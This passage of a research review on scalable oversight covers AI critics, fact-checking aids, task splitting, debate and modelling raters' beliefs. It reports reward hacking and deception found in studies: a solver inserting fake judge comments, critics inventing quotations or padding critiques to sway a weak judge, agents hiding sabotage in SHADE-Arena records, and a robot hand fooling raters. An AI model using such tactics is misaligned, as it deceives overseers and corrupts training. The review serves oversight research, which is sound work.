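In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic to summarise. There were only five pairings, and a better critic and a more careful judge always occurred together, so the results don't show which matters more.

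The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the pairings that gained, false positive rates fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while the judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing false negatives, since a false positive rewards a mistake. A second round of argument added no measurable improvement, so a single critique provides most of the benefit with less work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the same three pairings also improved in mathematics.

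### Evidence without a verdict

The critic's stance may be part of the problem, because it encourages the judge to agree instead of checking. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on people. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes the pages it finds, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its verdicts as a measure of confidence. The test set was 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, which careful raters had already labelled as accurate or not.

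The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, only one version clearly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. Workers who saw this version did better than unaided ones when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

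Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing the AI's confidence did not fix this problem, which researchers call overreliance, even though the confidence was low on all of these sentences. The quotations probably worked better because they spared raters the search but let them reach their own conclusions.

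When several raters saw the evidence and judged each hard sentence, their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. All of the gain over the AI alone comes from about 15% of the sentences. The 91.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they tested, and some raters had practised in earlier rounds.

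Practice mattered a great deal. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing such help as raters improve, because help that works for novices can hinder skilled raters.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend this success to nine sets of questions, including science, long reading passages and the detection of deception. More than 420 people took part, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. The combined system was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this difference from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was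 a poor guide to which questions these were. On deception, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

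### Splitting the work

Another way to make checking easier is to divide a question into parts a person can handle. OpenAI used this method in 2021 to train a model to summarise whole books. A rater who hasn't read the book can judge the summary of a long section by comparing it with summaries of the section's shorter parts.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts. The model answered the parts it was confident about, passed the others to people, and then combined the answers. On the questions where the AI was least confident, human accuracy rose by 25 points for long reading passages and 10 points for facts that people could look up. Accuracy didn't change for deception, and it fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions, about 15 per set.

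In the failed attempt to judge deception, the AI split a conversation about gardening into parts about gardening, and none of them covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Someone could likewise split the ibuprofen question into checkable facts about dose and blood pressure and never ask whether this user already has weak kidneys. Whoever chooses the parts has to know what might be wrong, just as someone writing a rubric does.

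Errors also accumulate. If an answer is right only when all nine of its parts are right, and each part is independently right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right only 63% of the time.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge can focus on the disputed points. For example, if one AI argues for taking ibuprofen without mentioning the risk to the kidneys, the other has a strong incentive to point it out.

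Early trials had mixed results. Debate worked best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win such debates made judges more accurate. Part of the benefit is that the debaters supply evidence the judge lacks. When the judge could already see everything, debate often did no better than having the judge answer directly.

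*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies, such as whether mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) raises safety concerns. The researchers aimed to have about half the judges start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges picked one of two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

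The rise after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the debate group started below 50%, so people who simply guessed again would have improved. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The difference between the final scores with debate and with a single adviser could also be due to chance. The best result came from groups with weighted votes, whose scores rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

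The gains were less consistent for weaker AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate with their fact-checking raters, and it neither helped nor misled them. The debate contained twice as much text as any other form of help, so the raters may have ignored it.

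### Seeing the process or the consequences

These methods don't help much when the value is absent from the output. If a model says it searched five databases, a log of its actions can show whether it did, but a better critique of its report can't. With the log included, the value is hidden rather than absent, and someone still has to find it in the log.

People may miss sabotage in records of an AI agent's work. One of the sets that Xu and colleagues used, SHADE-Arena, contains such records, including some in which the agent commits sabotage alongside its assigned task. People's majority verdicts were right on 42% of these questions and GPT-5-mini's on 58%. People noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing sabotage within routine operations. Using both would therefore be helpful if there were a way to tell in advance which verdict to trust.

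Showing raters the later consequences is harder, because it could take a year to learn whether code was easy to maintain, which is too long for training, but a forecast is quicker. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) used AI-simulated participants to try out plans for behavioural experiments, then had a model criticise the plans using the simulated results. Four of the paper's authors rated these critiques at 2.44 on average for importance and validity, against 2.31 for AI critiques without a simulation and 1.53 for critiques from people who had taken part in a real pilot. The small advantage over AI critiques without a simulation could be due to chance. Among problems that only one method had found, however, critiques based on simulations were rated significantly higher than the others. A simulation can only reveal consequences that its model predicts correctly, and these ratings measured the quality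 of the critiques, not whether the revised experiments worked.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests leaving the rater uninformed and correcting the feedback afterwards. Its example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and raters who saw a video thought it had succeeded. Ordinary training rewards the hovering, but a developer who knows what the raters believed can conclude that they value grasping and reward that instead.

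Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a set of features, each with a value to the rater:

true value = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

rater's score = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …

Here v is the value of a feature, f is how much of the feature is actually present, and b is how much the rater believes is present. The developer, who knows the scores and the beliefs, solves the second equation for the values and substitutes them into the first.

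In the earlier CUDA example, the rater scored a silent log at −0.6 after estimating a 10% chance of a hidden failure. Dividing −0.6 by 0.1 gives −6, the true value of a hidden failure. With that value, openness is worth 0.5 on average and suppressing errors is worth 0, so training favours openness.

The correction is fragile, though. If the developer thinks the rater saw a 15% chance of a hidden failure, the same calculation gives −4. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 1 and is again the top-scoring option. In this example, any estimate above 12% leads to the wrong result. If the rater never suspected a hidden failure, their score for the silent log contains no information about how bad one would be.

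The exact method requires the developer to know which features the rater thinks in, how the AI's real behaviour maps onto them, and what the rater believed about each output. The rater's values must add up in the way the equations assume, and their scores must reflect those values accurately. The rater's beliefs must also vary enough across outputs to determine the value of every combination of features that can actually occur. Lang and Forré call this last condition completeness, and it fails for the rater who never suspects a hidden failure.

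Nobody can write down a person's features exactly, but the paper shows that a substitute can work. The substitute must be complete and flexible enough to represent every set of values and scores that the true model of the rater allows. The paper proposes building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain the concepts people use. The work is theoretical, and the proposal has not been tested with real raters. It would also depend on the AI model understanding both what happened and what people believed, which shifts much of the problem to that model.

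### When raters trust the assistant

The same worry applies to every remedy that uses an AI assistant. The assistant may have learned from much the same data as the model under training, and so miss the same errors. If raters tend to follow it, training also rewards whatever makes the assistant convincing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

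Peer review offers some evidence of how an assistant's habits spread. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that many of the weaknesses in AI reviews, mainly those written by the latest models, came from deep in papers' appendices. Appendix-related weaknesses have since risen in human reviews too, to 27.6%. Reviewers may be passing on what their AI assistants found, although longer appendices could have contributed.

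*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper proves little, and the critique may have been right, but raters who all rely on one critique will also miss anything it overlooks.

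One response is to withhold the assistant's verdict from raters, which the fact-checking trial supports, at least for inexperienced raters. Another is to use judges whose errors differ. When Carro and colleagues let panels of similar judges deliberate, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often. Supporters of debate rely most on a third response, now seriously tested, which is to give the persuasive assistant an opponent that gains from exposing it.

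### Debate inside a training loop

Help that works on a fixed set of answers may fail once a model learns to get around it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The researchers used the correct final answers only to measure the results.

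Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth about as strongly as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. As with Rubric Dropout, the stability matters most to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

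In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Critics also learned to attack nearly every solution, even when instructed to confirm correct ones. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as a normal judge given one critique. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

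This partly supports both sides of the argument. Persuasiveness did become a proxy, but the opposing incentives kept it from dominating. When the researchers trained the critic directly to classify solutions, it became accurate, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. Shared blind spots were therefore probably not the main limit here.

Two simpler remedies failed in the same experiments. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing one, and making the solver number its steps lowered its peak accuracy.

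The table separates the remedies that have faced a model in training from those that have worked only on fixed outputs.

| Remedy | On fixed outputs | In a training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Expert standards and rubrics | AI judge of news sources | Yes, though models exploited gaps in rubrics |
| AI critiques | People and AI judges | Yes, in mathematics, with an AI judge |
| Quotations without a verdict | People checking facts | Not in these trials |
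| Teams of people and AI raters | Nine further sets of questions, little gain | Not in these trials |
| Splitting the work | Gains on some tasks, losses on others | Yes, for book summaries |
| Two-sided debate | People and AI judges | Yes, with AI judges |
| Modelling the rater's beliefs | Theoretical examples | No |

Showing raters quotations without a verdict is the remedy with the best evidence from people, but its effect on training is unknown. A model that learned which sentences raters check might write misleading claims that are easy to find quotations for. Debate has been tested in training, but its most encouraging result there involved no human judges.

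Mathematics is also a favourable place to test debate, because a critic can often point to a definite mistake. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a plain-language account of the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton stress that much of the behaviour people care about is fuzzier, such as whether a coding agent writes code that others can maintain. Two models could argue about that indefinitely, and researchers would have no answer key to show them when the judge had started to reward the better arguer.
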